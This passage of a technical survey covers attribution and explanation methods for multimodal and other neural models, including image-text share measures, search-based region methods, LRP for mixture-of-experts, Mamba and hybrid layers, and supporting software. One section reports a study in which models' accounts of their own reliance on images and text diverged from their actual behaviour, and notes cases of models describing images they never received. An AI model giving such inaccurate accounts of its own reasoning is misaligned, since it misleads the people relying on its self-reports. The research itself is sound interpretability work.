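The smoothing step sorts the nine values around each point and averages them, with the most weight on the median, which removes isolated bright spots.

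Suppose an image has three patches, showing a fork, a plate and a wall. The raw map for "fork" is (3, 2, 0), and "plate", the only relevant earlier word, has the map (1, 4, 0). The "plate" map best fits the "fork" map when multiplied by 11/17, or about 0.65. Subtracting this scaled map leaves 2.35 on the fork patch and −0.59 on the plate patch, and the negative value becomes zero.

However, the same step can erase real evidence. In "a brown dog", both words depend on the same patches. If "brown" has the map (4, 0) and "dog" has (2, 0), the best multiple is 0.5, and subtracting 0.5 × (4, 0) leaves (0, 0) for "dog".

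Li and colleagues evaluated TAM for plausibility. They measured how well the map of an object's name overlaps with the object's outline, and how much of the image stays dark for words such as "the" and "is". Their main score is the harmonic mean of the two. On captions for COCO photographs, TAM scored 5.5 to 11.0 points higher than CAM in seven models.

The TAM paper rejected removal tests because hiding part of an image changes what the model writes, so the word being explained may disappear. But a test can keep the original text fixed and measure only the word's probability, as the tests on long answers did. The paper's own measure also favors TAM, because it rewards dark maps for words such as "the", and subtracting earlier maps is bound to darken them.

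### Reading several grids

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, keep the idea of subtraction and add a correction for the grid. Their method, ERCR, runs the model on the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size. The borders between tokens fall in different places each time, so an object that one grid splits may fit into a single token in another. ERCR computes the CAM map for the same word in each version, stretches the maps back to the original image, scales them to run from 0 to 1 and averages them:

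$$A_i^{\text{ER}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Omega_m \left( A_i^{(m)} \right)$$

where $\Omega_m$ maps version $m$ back onto the original image and $M$ is 3. Evidence that recurs in every version survives, while a spot that appears in only one loses two thirds of its brightness.

ERCR then subtracts an average of the earlier words' maps, as TAM does, but with different weights. It compares the model's 50 likeliest next tokens at each earlier position $k$ with the 50 likeliest at the explained word. If the two lists share $o_d$ tokens among their top $d$, their similarity is

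$$r_k = (1 - p) \sum_d p^{d-1} \, \frac{o_d}{d}$$

with $p = 0.8$, so that the top of the lists counts most. The weight of an earlier word is $(1 - r_k) / \sum_l (1 - r_l)$. ERCR thus gives the most weight to unrelated words, whereas TAM gives it to related ones. The argument for ERCR's choice is that the map of an unrelated word is less likely to contain evidence for the current one.

These are the scores for Qwen2-VL-2B on COCO captions:

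| Method | Overlap with objects | Image left dark for function words | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 5.7 | 96.5 | 10.8 |
| AttnLRP | 9.9 | 52.4 | 16.7 |
| CAM | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| TAM | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| ERCR | 29.4 | 91.6 | 44.5 |

Most of ERCR's lead over TAM comes from function words. With a single grid, equal weights score 35.7, TAM's weights 39.1 and ERCR's weights 41.8, but the overlap with objects barely changes (27.8, 27.4 and 27.1). Nearly opposite weightings both beat equal weights, so the result doesn't support either explanation of why subtraction helps. For object names, subtraction also removed 58% of the score inside the object's outline, along with 83% of the score outside it.

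Liang, Huang and colleagues also ran the removal test that Li and colleagues had avoided. They kept the caption fixed, removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured the fall in the log-probability of each object's name. On Qwen2-VL-2B, removing the top 10% of pixels lowered the log-probability by 0.871 for CAM, 0.942 for TAM and 1.205 for ERCR, which left the names with 42%, 39% and 30% of their original probability.

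| Model | CAM | TAM | ERCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.871 | 0.942 | 1.205 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.164 | 0.758 | 1.043 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.123 | 1.067 | 1.242 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.188 | 0.968 | 1.260 |

This is better evidence for ERCR than the overlap scores. On Qwen2-VL-2B, TAM leads CAM by nine points in plausibility but only slightly in faithfulness. On the InternVL models, both corrections clearly help. The test covers only object names, so it doesn't show how the methods handle verbs or spatial relations.

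ERCR took 1.93 seconds per caption on an A100 processor, compared with 1.61 for TAM, and used hardly any more memory. Both methods need the model's internal vectors and output weights, so they work only on models whose weights are available.

### Searching for a small set of regions

Another approach treats the model as a black box and searches for the parts of the image that preserve the answer. EAGLE, which Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, divides the image into 64 irregular regions that follow colour boundaries. It scores a set of regions $S$ by how likely the reply's tokens $y_i$ are when only $S$ is visible, and how unlikely they become when $S$ is hidden:

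$$F(S) = \sum_i p(y_i \mid S) + \sum_i \left( 1 - p(y_i \mid V \setminus S) \right)$$

where $V$ is the set of all regions. The search is greedy. It adds whichever region raises $F$ most, then repeats until it has ranked them all. With 64 regions it tries 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets, and each set needs two runs of the model.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE took 436 seconds to explain single words, while TAM took 4.9. Restoring image regions in EAGLE's order brought the word's probability back faster, averaging 0.81 over the insertion curve compared with 0.58 for TAM. Removing regions in each method's order gave averages of 0.21 for EAGLE and 0.32 for TAM, where lower is better. However, EAGLE optimises almost exactly what these tests measure, so some of its advantage is built in.

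On LLaVA-1.5, TAM's insertion score (0.39) was lower than its deletion score (0.42), whereas a random order should make the two about equal. TAM's brightest point lay on the named object only 14% of the time, compared with 78% for EAGLE. Yet in ERCR's tests, TAM's overlap with objects was as good on LLaVA-1.5-7B as on Qwen2-VL-2B, so two measures of localisation can give conflicting results for the same method and model.

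*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that greedy search can miss regions that matter only in combination. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.3 given region C alone, 0 given A or B alone, and 0.9 given A and B together. A greedy search picks C first, so it can't return the best pair.

Their method, published in July 2026 and called TRACE, fixes the number of regions $k$ in advance and searches whole sets:

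1. Give every region the same chance of selection.
2. Draw many random sets of $k$ regions and measure the answer's probability with only those regions visible.
3. Keep the best-scoring sets and count how often each region appears in them.
4. Raise the chances of the regions that appear often, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

TRACE returns the best set it has tried, which may not be the best possible set. A companion method, CoPAIR, groups neighbouring regions and tests the groups individually and in pairs.

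Gu and colleagues tested both on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in a photograph, and on RePOPE, a version with corrected labels. Starting the greedy search from TRACE's set improved the insertion score on POPE only from 0.931 to 0.935 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 0.915 to 0.917 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Starting there saved about 4% of roughly 4,200 model runs.

On RePOPE, showing the model only the small set of regions selected by TRACE corrected 255 of 270 errors (94%) by Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 (96%) by LLaVA-1.5-7B. CoPAIR corrected 84% and 83%, and two gradient-based methods corrected between 68% and 73%. TRACE took about 16 seconds per question on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 22 on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

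These repairs require knowing the right answer, because the search looks for regions that make that answer likely. They also don't prove that the hidden regions caused the mistake, because with only two possible answers and many sets of regions to try, some set may well produce either answer. A useful control would be to run the same search on correct answers and see how often it can make them wrong.

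### Comparing image with text

The maps discussed so far cover only the image. To tell whether an answer came from the image or the prompt, we need to score both on the same scale, but the usual scores aren't directly comparable between the two.

LLaVA-1.5 represents an image as 576 visual tokens. If each visual token scores 0.002 and each word of a 12-word question scores 0.05, the image totals 1.15 and the text 0.60. The image then contributes almost twice as much as the text by the sum, although the mean score is 25 times higher for a word than for a visual token. The sum is the natural measure of each input's total share if the scores are complete. The mean depends on how many tokens the model uses for the image. If the model merged patches into 144 tokens and the total stayed the same, the mean would quadruple for the same picture.

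The baselines for images and text also differ. A blurred image keeps its colours and large shapes, while a padding token keeps nothing of the word it replaces. Text can therefore look more important than the image just because the test removes more of its information.

The best-known measure of shares is *MM-SHAP*, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in 2022. It estimates a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every word and patch, and adds up the absolute values for each type of input:

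$$\text{image share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}$$

The measure divides the image into about as many patches as there are text tokens, usually 16. In 2024, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* extended it to models that generate text. The text contributed more than the image on every task, though the image contributed more when the models explained their answers than when they gave them.

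Because MM-SHAP sums absolute values, many small scores can add up to a large contribution even when their effects cancel. If half of the 576 visual tokens score 0.002 and half score −0.002, their net effect is zero, but MM-SHAP counts 1.15 for the image. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) therefore reports an average per feature next to the total. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) argues that MM-SHAP also discards the direction of each effect, ignores interactions and is sensitive to masking. It proposes separating information that only one input provides, information that both share, and information that arises only from their combination.

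*When Language Overrules* (2025) corrects for token counts using attention instead. If the scores above were attention weights, the text would receive 34% of the attention with 2% of the tokens, which would count as strong text dominance. This measure describes where attention goes, so it has all the problems of treating attention as an explanation.

Splitting the credit between image and text also hides their joint effects. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which deals with classifiers, reports joint effects separately. If the log-odds of an answer are 0 with neither input, 1 with either alone and 4 with both, its method gives 1 to each input and 2 to their interaction. Shapley values would give each input 2, hiding that half of the effect requires both. The paper uses altered versions of the image and text, rather than blanks, to represent "neither input", so its results depend on how it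 searches for those versions.

### Tracing evidence through multimodal reasoning

VTRACE, which Yuan and colleagues published in September 2026, addresses both this comparison and the problem of long reasoning. When they tested older methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, answer letters and punctuation ranked highest. In one example, the model correctly counted two dogs, but the ten highest-scoring tokens from two leading methods included no part of the image.

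VTRACE begins by scoring how much each token $i$ contributes directly to a later token $j$:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\left[ \sum_h \alpha_{ji} \, \tilde{f}_i \cdot \Delta_j \right]^+}{\lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

Here $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention weight in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\Delta_j$ is everything the attention layer adds to token $j$. The vector $\tilde{f}_i$ is the projected value vector of token $i$ minus the average of these vectors over all input tokens of the same type (image or text). The subtraction highlights what distinguishes one patch from the others but also removes evidence that all patches share, such as the colour of a plain wall that fills the picture.

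Next, VTRACE divides the matrix by its largest entry and adds up all paths from each token to the answer, much as CAGE does for text. It then multiplies each token's total by 1 plus the total of all paths into that token. Suppose there are four tokens, the last is the answer, and each token has a link of 0.5 to every later one. Counting only outgoing paths gives the first three tokens 1.125, 0.75 and 0.5, which favours the first token only because it has more paths to the answer. Multiplying by the incoming factors of 1, 1.5 and 2.25 gives all three tokens 1.125.

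A token therefore also gets credit for evidence it only passes on. This matters for the comparison because a question word whose representation includes information from the image can get credit for what the image shows.

The last step sets the totals for image and text by experiment. VTRACE replaces all image tokens with padding, then all prompt words, then both, and records how far the log-probability of the reply falls each time. Call these drops $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$. The image's contribution is its Shapley value:

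$$\phi_I = \frac{1}{2} \left( D_I + D_{IT} - D_T \right)$$

If the drops are 2, 5 and 6, the image contributes 1.5 and the text 4.5, so the image's share is 25%. In the example with 576 visual tokens, VTRACE would multiply each visual token's score by 0.17, which lowers the image's total from 1.15 to 0.20 while the text's total stays at 0.60. If either contribution is zero or negative, VTRACE leaves the scores unchanged.

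Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions. They kept each reply fixed, then blurred image regions and replaced words with padding in order of their scores. When they ranked image and text together, VTRACE improved the average insertion score by 7.1% and the deletion score by 18.0%. Switching off its parts shows where the gains come from:

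| Version | Image only, insertion | Image only, deletion | Image and text, insertion | Image and text, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Averages not subtracted | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Direct links only | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Totals not adjusted | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Following all paths matters most. In one picture of a police officer, it raised a relevant patch of the officer's cap from 164th to 2nd among 176 patches. Adjusting the totals helps only slightly, and it can't change the image-only results because it doesn't change how the patches are ranked.

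In these tests, AttnLRP had the best image-only deletion score of the older methods on three of the six benchmarks, but on Qwen2-VL-2B its attributions overlapped with objects far less than CAM's did.

The methods differ widely in what they need and how long they take. The times come from different models and computers, so only large differences mean anything:

| Method | Access required | Typical time |
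|---|---|---|
| TAM | Internal vectors and output weights | 1.6 seconds per caption |
| ERCR | Internal vectors and output weights | 1.9 seconds per caption |
| VTRACE | Attention weights, value vectors and the vectors between layers | 0.26 seconds per reply |
| EAGLE | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | Four to seven minutes per word or caption on most models |
| TRACE | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | 16 to 22 seconds per question |

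VTRACE used 31 gigabytes of memory at about 3,000 tokens, compared with 87 for AttnLRP. EAGLE and TRACE could in principle explain a commercial model if its interface accepts edited images and returns the probability of a given reply.

### Invented objects and missing images

Models sometimes name objects that aren't in the picture. An attribution map for such a word can be useful if the error has a visual cause. Chen and colleagues traced one case where LLaVA-1.5 wrongly wrote "snowboard" to a surfboard in the picture. In another photograph, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden by a fork, but identified it once they covered the head of the fork. If the model named the object based on the text alone, a faithful map should be nearly empty.

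EAGLE therefore also measures whether a word depends on the image at all. It restores the regions one by one, records the word's probability $p_r$ after each, and adds up how far the values lie above their minimum:

$$I = \sum_r \left( p_r - \min_j p_j \right)$$

This catches cases that a comparison of the full image with a blank one would miss. If the word's probability is 0.3 with the blank image, then 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 as three regions are added in turn, the comparison gives zero and EAGLE's score is 0.5. But the formula leaves out the blank image. If the first region raises the probability to 0.9 and it stays there, the score is zero and the word appears to come from the text.

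Removing the image or the text entirely is cruder but easier to interpret. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) used this to check ten models' descriptions of their own use of images and text, including those of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave a model either the image or the text, asked what it would answer with both, and then supplied the missing one. When the task was to classify films by poster and plot summary, the missing input changed the answer in 70% of cases in the median setting. On every task, the median rate at which models predicted a change was below 10%.

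When the models had both inputs, their reports implied in 49% of cases that they would have given the same answer from the plot summary alone but not from the poster alone. When the models actually received one input at a time, this pattern appeared in 26% of cases. Part of the gap between predicted and actual changes depends on the wording of the prompt, which told models that repeating their answer was normal. In two models tested without that hint, the median predicted change for films rose from 10% to 32%. Still, across all the alternative wordings Javadov and colleagues tried, actual changes exceeded predicted ones in 52 of 64 settings. Asking a model what it relied on therefore cannot replace testing it. They also cite work in which models gave detailed descriptions of images they had not received.

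A missing image also provides a simple check on attribution methods, because an absent input should get no credit. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) calls any credit it does get "phantom attribution". The result can depend on the method's baseline. If a grey image replaces the missing one, Integrated Gradients with the same grey image as its baseline automatically gives it zero attribution. With a black baseline, the method may give the grey pixels a nonzero score, which is correct if the model responds differently to grey than to black.

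### Audio and video

In video, attributions also get blurred in time. Qwen2-VL merges neighbouring frames into shared tokens, so Li and colleagues repeated every frame to give each its own map. They give examples for video but no measurements, and leave audio to future work. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so removing one changes the output little even if the scene is essential. Silence is an awkward baseline for sound because a model may treat it as a pause in the music or speech.

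Most of the evidence concerns each modality's share of the total attribution. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) applied MM-SHAP to two models that answer questions about music. The more accurate model relied more on the text. The scores could still pick out the relevant sounds when the audio's total share was low, so a small share doesn't mean that a model ignores the recording. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) computes Shapley values for models that recognize speech from sound and lip movements, with a separate score for each piece of the input and each word the model writes.

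*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) measured how much video, audio and text each added to the accuracy of ten models by corrupting them in different combinations. For VideoLLaMA2, the contributions were 0.28, 0.14 and 0.33. Seven of the ten models had at least one negative contribution, so the paper gives no percentages for those models. Taking absolute values, as MM-SHAP does, would have made inputs that lowered accuracy appear to raise it.

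Joint effects also appear here. In one task in *Lluna* (2026), which combines separate models for each type of input, subtitles had an average contribution of −0.007 nats (a unit of log-probability), which alone would make them look useless. But they had positive interactions of about 0.029 nats with both the sound and the picture. All these figures describe whole inputs, and few tests check whether an attribution map finds the right second of a recording.

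## Does a method that works on one architecture work on the next?

In 2024, Mehri and colleagues tested how well attribution methods carry over between architectures by comparing them on seven vision transformers. All seven classify ImageNet photographs, but they differ in size, pretraining and some of their layers. For example, EVA2-S has gated feed-forward layers, and SigLIP-L has no class token, the extra token that many vision transformers use to summarise the image.

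The researchers used the deletion test described earlier, which removes the most relevant patches first, on 1,000 photographs. Higher scores are better:

| Method | ViT-L | EVA2-S | BEiT2-L | FlexiViT-L | SigLIP-L | CLIP-H | DeiT3-H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.5 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 32.8 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 25.4 |
| Gradient×Input | 33.9 | 32.3 | 21.8 | 19.9 | 40.8 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 30.7 |
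| Integrated Gradients | 35.9 | 34.8 | 23.2 | 22.3 | 44.0 | 31.0 | 33.2 | 32.1 |
| Raw attention | 39.1 | 50.8 | 29.5 | 41.7 | – | 42.5 | 52.0 | 42.6 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 51.8 | 40.7 | 30.8 | 53.0 | – | 51.0 | 64.6 | 48.7 |
| CP-LRP | 33.2 | 48.0 | 26.2 | 24.9 | 55.4 | 34.4 | 56.3 | 39.8 |
| AttnLRP | 41.8 | 63.5 | 37.7 | 21.8 | 62.2 | 46.7 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Gradient×Input, repaired | 40.5 | 64.1 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 51.1 | 43.1 | 47.7 | 45.1 |
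| FullGrad+, repaired | 62.4 | 71.7 | 50.0 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 61.1 | 71.5 | 64.2 |

AttnLRP scored three times as high as a random order on EVA2-S but hardly better than random on FlexiViT-L. It beat CP-LRP on five models and lost on two, including DeiT3-H, where it trailed by almost 16 points. The removal order doesn't explain the loss on DeiT3-H, because CP-LRP still led by 71.2 to 60.8 when Mehri and colleagues averaged the results of both removal orders. Raw attention averaged 42.6 on the six models where it applies, slightly better than AttnLRP's 42.0.

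Changing the images made less difference to the ranking. On a single model, ViT-B, AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on all four datasets, which included bone X-rays and photographs of pets.

Noise may explain some of AttnLRP's low scores. When Achtibat and colleagues tested ViT-B-16, the gamma rule more than doubled CP-LRP's score, while the new attention rules added little. Mehri and colleagues don't give a gamma setting for either version of LRP in their description of the experiments. If they used the epsilon rule throughout, they tested AttnLRP without the rule that mattered most on images, and their results are little evidence of how a tuned version would perform.

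But tuned settings don't carry over automatically either, so someone has to find good ones for each model. Researchers have chosen very different values even for the same architecture. For the convolution that turns patches into vectors in ViT-B-16, Achtibat and colleagues set gamma to 0.25, while *Always Keep Your Promises* set it to 130.

Implementation also seems to matter. On DeiT3-H, CP-LRP scores 56.3 and repaired Gradient×Input scores 47.7, although their formulas differ only at activation functions and gates. That difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because DeiT3-H has no gates and the activation repair made almost no difference on EVA2-S. On ViT-L, which also has no gates, CP-LRP does worse than repaired Gradient×Input (33.2 against 40.5). If methods with nearly identical formulas can score 7 to 9 points apart, smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence that one method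 is better than another.

Repaired FullGrad+ transfers best. It scores highest on six of the seven models and beats a random order by at least 31 points on each. Most of its lead over AttnLRP comes from adding up scores from every layer, since repaired Gradient×Input, which scores only the input, does no better than AttnLRP on average. Summing AttnLRP's relevance over the layers might improve it too.

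The repairs carried over well. Mehri and colleagues applied them to eight gradient methods, and the deletion score rose in 53 of 54 combinations of method and model. The repairs also helped on MLP-Mixer, a vision model without attention, which fits the earlier finding that normalisation causes most of the damage to attributions. On the bone X-rays, however, they lowered the score of Gradient×Input from 25.5 to 21.6.

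### Models of single cells

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, November 2026) compared attribution methods on three single-cell models, which predict properties of a cell, such as its type, from how active each of its genes is. Two are versions of Cell2Sentence, which adapts ordinary language models and represents a cell as a list of gene names, from most to least active. The third, scGPT, gives each gene a vector that combines its name with its activity.

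They trained a linear classifier on top of each model and measured ABPC for the logit of the predicted cell type. Scores are comparable only within a column:

| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient×Input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
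| LRP, constant attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP's attention rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |

Both versions of LRP beat every other method on all three models. Integrated Gradients is almost as good as LRP on Pythia, but it is barely better than random on Gemma 2 and far worse on scGPT. Testing on one model isn't enough, because a researcher who tested only Pythia might reasonably have chosen Integrated Gradients.

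The better attention rule also differs between models. AttnLRP's rules work better on Pythia and scGPT, while treating attention weights as constant works better on Gemma 2. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this test to choose the rules for each model, which slightly favours LRP, but LRP would have come first with either choice. All three models are transformers, so we can't tell from this result how well LRP works on other architectures.

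The input format can also make the scores harder to interpret. Cell2Sentence lists genes from most to least active, and relevance was concentrated on the first genes in the list, most strongly with Gemma 2. Those genes may be informative because they are the most active, or the model may give more weight to early positions regardless of which genes are there. The scores can't separate these explanations because a gene's position always depends on its activity.

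For a harder task, the researchers added a module to scGPT that predicts how a cell responds when an experimenter alters one gene. The simulated data came from a known network of genes that regulate one another. The relevance of the input naming the altered gene agreed well with the effect of removing that input (rank correlation of 0.81). Replacing AttnLRP's attention rules with constant weights in the new module hardly changed the gene rankings.

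Across the altered genes, the share of relevance that went to this input also correlated with prediction quality, at 0.90, or 0.67 after the researchers controlled for simple properties of the output. But the attributions recovered the network much less accurately than the measured changes in gene activity did. The model was only moderately accurate, and a faithful attribution will reproduce its mistakes about the biology.

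### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feed-forward layer with several parallel ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and uses only the best few. In Mixtral 8x7b, which Achtibat and colleagues tested, the router picks two of eight experts. A softmax over their two scores gives weights $g_e$, and the layer's output is a weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_{e \in S} g_e(x) \, E_e(x)$$

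Here $S$ is the set of chosen experts and $E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$. Once the router has chosen the experts, the layer works much like attention, because each weight multiplies a vector that also depends on the input. An attribution method can therefore hold the weights constant or send some of the relevance through their softmax. Achtibat and colleagues' rule for this layer accounted for much of AttnLRP's gain on Mixtral.

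The router's choice of experts is harder to attribute. Suppose the router gives experts A, B and C scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 and uses the two with the highest scores. The experts would return 1, 5 and −5. The weights for A and B are about 0.52 and 0.48, so the output is about 2.9. If removing a word lowers B's score by 0.2, C replaces B and the output drops to about −1.7.

The gradient with respect to B's score predicts that the output will fall by 0.2, but it falls by 4.6. C gets no gradient and no relevance because an unused expert takes no part in computing the output. Gradient and LRP maps therefore explain the output given the chosen experts, and they can miss a word whose main effect was on which experts ran.

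### State-space layers

State-space models such as Mamba, from 2023, use a running memory instead of comparing every pair of tokens. In simplified form, with single numbers in place of vectors, the memory $h_t$ and output $y_t$ at token $t$ are

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t$$

The coefficient $a_t$ sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps, $b_t$ how much of the new token it adds, and $c_t$ how much of the memory it outputs. In older state-space models these coefficients were fixed, which made the layer linear and easy to attribute. Mamba computes them from the current token, so it can, for example, keep a name and drop a filler word. Each step therefore multiplies quantities that depend on the input, so ordinary gradients break conservation, as they do in attention.

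Take two tokens with $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 1$, and let $b_t$ and $c_t$ be 1. Suppose the second token sets its own retention, with $a_2 = 0.5 x_2$. If the memory starts empty, the output after the second token is $0.5 x_2 x_1 + x_2 = 3$. These are the scores:

| Method | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| LRP, constant coefficients | 2 | 1 | 3 |
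| LRP, equal split at the product | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out, value set to zero | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Gradient×Input counts the product twice. Either LRP rule corrects this, whether it holds one factor constant or splits the relevance equally between the two. In Mamba itself, the retention factor is an exponential of a quantity that depends on the token, so it isn't proportional to the input. As with softmax weights, holding it constant restores completeness, but an equal split doesn't. Holding it constant also means that the second token gets no credit for preserving the first.

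An attribution rule is easiest to reuse when the new architecture contains the same operation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took two rules from MambaLRP, a 2024 version of LRP for Mamba models, and used them on their single-cell transformers. One rule passes all relevance straight through an activation function, and the other splits it equally at a gate. The equal-split rule had already appeared in 2019 in work on LSTMs, so researchers have now used it on LSTMs, Mamba models and transformers.

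Writing out the recurrence also gives a weight for every pair of tokens. The contribution of token $s$ to the output at a later token $t$ is

$$c_t \, (a_t a_{t-1} \cdots a_{s+1}) \, b_s x_s$$

The factor in front of $x_s$ acts as an attention weight, so one can draw attention-like maps for Mamba or multiply them across layers as rollout does. These maps would have most of the faults of attention maps.

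### Linear attention and hybrids

*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that linear attention, which drops the softmax to save time on long inputs, also uses a running memory. This memory has a fixed size, so it can't reproduce every detail of a long text.

Many recent models therefore combine the two. Tan and colleagues name Qwen and MiniMax-M1 as examples that use linear attention in some layers and ordinary attention in others. Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, call hybrids the design of choice for frontier models. The most common arrangement has one layer of ordinary attention followed by many layers that need less compute.

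In a model with three linear attention layers for each ordinary one, attention maps cover only a quarter of the layers that move information between tokens, because the linear layers have no softmax weights. One of Cooper and colleagues' examples shows what the maps can miss. The input is a list of items, then a number that specifies which item to return, then a long stretch of blanks. An attention layer can fetch the item as soon as the number appears, and a recurrent layer can carry it to the end. The model then outputs the answer at the last position, but that position's attention weights never point to the item.

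A backward pass can follow this route if it has rules for both kinds of layer. The linear layers in recent models are often more complicated than Mamba's. One common type, the gated delta rule, updates a memory matrix $S_t$ like this:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} \left( I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top \right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key and value, $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the token writes to it. The token's query then reads the updated memory. What a token writes reaches the output as a product of four input-dependent quantities: $\beta$, the value, the key and a later query. If the program treats them as one product, an equal split gives each a quarter of the relevance. If it multiplies them one at a time in that order, an equal split at each step gives the query half, the key a quarter, and $\beta$ and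 the value an eighth each.

The term in brackets also lets a token erase what an earlier one stored. Suppose a text says a car is red and later corrects the colour to blue. If both mentions have the same key of length 1 and $\beta_t$ is 1, the second value replaces the first. Holding everything except the values constant then gives "blue" all the relevance and "red" none. These scores correctly describe what the memory contains, but they don't show that "blue" removed "red". If the target score is the logit of "blue" minus that of "red", deleting the correction would remove support for "blue" and restore support for "red", so the correction matters more than its relevance suggests.

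Hybrids can also mix the two kinds of attention within a layer. Tan and colleagues' HydraHead keeps ordinary attention only for heads important for retrieving information, and rescales the outputs of both kinds before combining them. An attribution method has to trace contributions through this extra normalisation.

Text-diffusion models start with masked positions and fill them in over several passes, often many words at a time. An attribution of the last pass may give most of the credit to words the model filled in earlier, as happens with reasoning tokens in ordinary language models. Tracing the credit back to the prompt then means following it through every pass.

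### Keeping the software up to date

Even a good attribution rule needs code that applies it to the model being studied. LXT, the library for AttnLRP, supports LLaMA, Qwen 2 and 3, Gemma 3, BERT, GPT-2 and one implementation of vision transformers, none of which combines attention with recurrent layers.

Each new model needs its own file of patches. For a typical language model, the developer has to change the backward pass of the activation functions, any gates, both products inside attention, and the normalisation layers. The patches attach to model code in Hugging Face's software library, which includes most open models. According to LXT's documentation, Hugging Face's regular updates will break dependencies.

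LXT also has an older, slower variant that its developers no longer maintain. The Mixtral example in LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* uses this variant, and Mixtral isn't on the newer variant's list of supported models. So anyone reproducing AttnLRP's results on a mixture-of-experts model may have to use the unmaintained variant.

Code that runs on a new architecture can still give doubtful results. The LXT package page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, lists Qwen 2 as working but warns that attributions for Qwen 3 are skewed towards the first token. The first token is often an attention sink, so the skew might come from the model, the method or LXT's patch. For GPT-2, the page recommends explaining the difference between two outputs. It also notes that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

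A faulty patch may produce no error message. If a new model contains a gate that the patch doesn't cover, the ordinary gradient still flows through it and doubles the credit on that path. If the method is complete, comparing the sum of the scores with the logit can reveal the mistake, and Mehri and colleagues checked their own code this way. The check is less useful for AttnLRP, because its softmax rule leaves some relevance on bias terms even when the code is correct.

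### Rules for operations instead of models

*Always Keep Your Promises* introduced DynamicLRP in December 2025. The method is designed to avoid patches. Libraries such as PyTorch record all of a model's operations in a graph so they can compute gradients. DynamicLRP works backwards through this graph and applies a propagation rule to each operation. It has rules for 47 operations, including addition, matrix multiplication, softmax and reshaping, so a model that uses only those 47 should need no new code.

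The main technical obstacle is that the graph stores only what the gradient needs. For an addition $c = a + b$, both slopes are 1, so PyTorch keeps neither $a$ nor $b$. But LRP needs both to decide how much relevance each should get. DynamicLRP solves this with placeholders, which the paper calls promises:

1. When the program reaches an operation whose inputs are missing, it creates a promise and stores the relevance there.
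2. It continues backwards through the graph. At each operation on the way, it notes the forward calculation and the relevance rule.
3. When it finds an operation that did store its values, it repeats the noted calculations in forward order to rebuild the missing input.
4. Once it has all the inputs, it divides the stored relevance and applies the noted rules, which brings the relevance up to the point the search has reached.

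Residual connections can stall this process, because one input of an addition may lie behind an operation that cannot proceed until it receives relevance from that same addition. The program then searches ahead for the value and moves the relevance later. In ViT-B-16, 224 of the 779 recorded operations needed a promise. DynamicLRP still ran faster than LXT on that model (9.7 against 6.0 iterations per second), but it used more memory (1.6 against 0.96 gigabytes).

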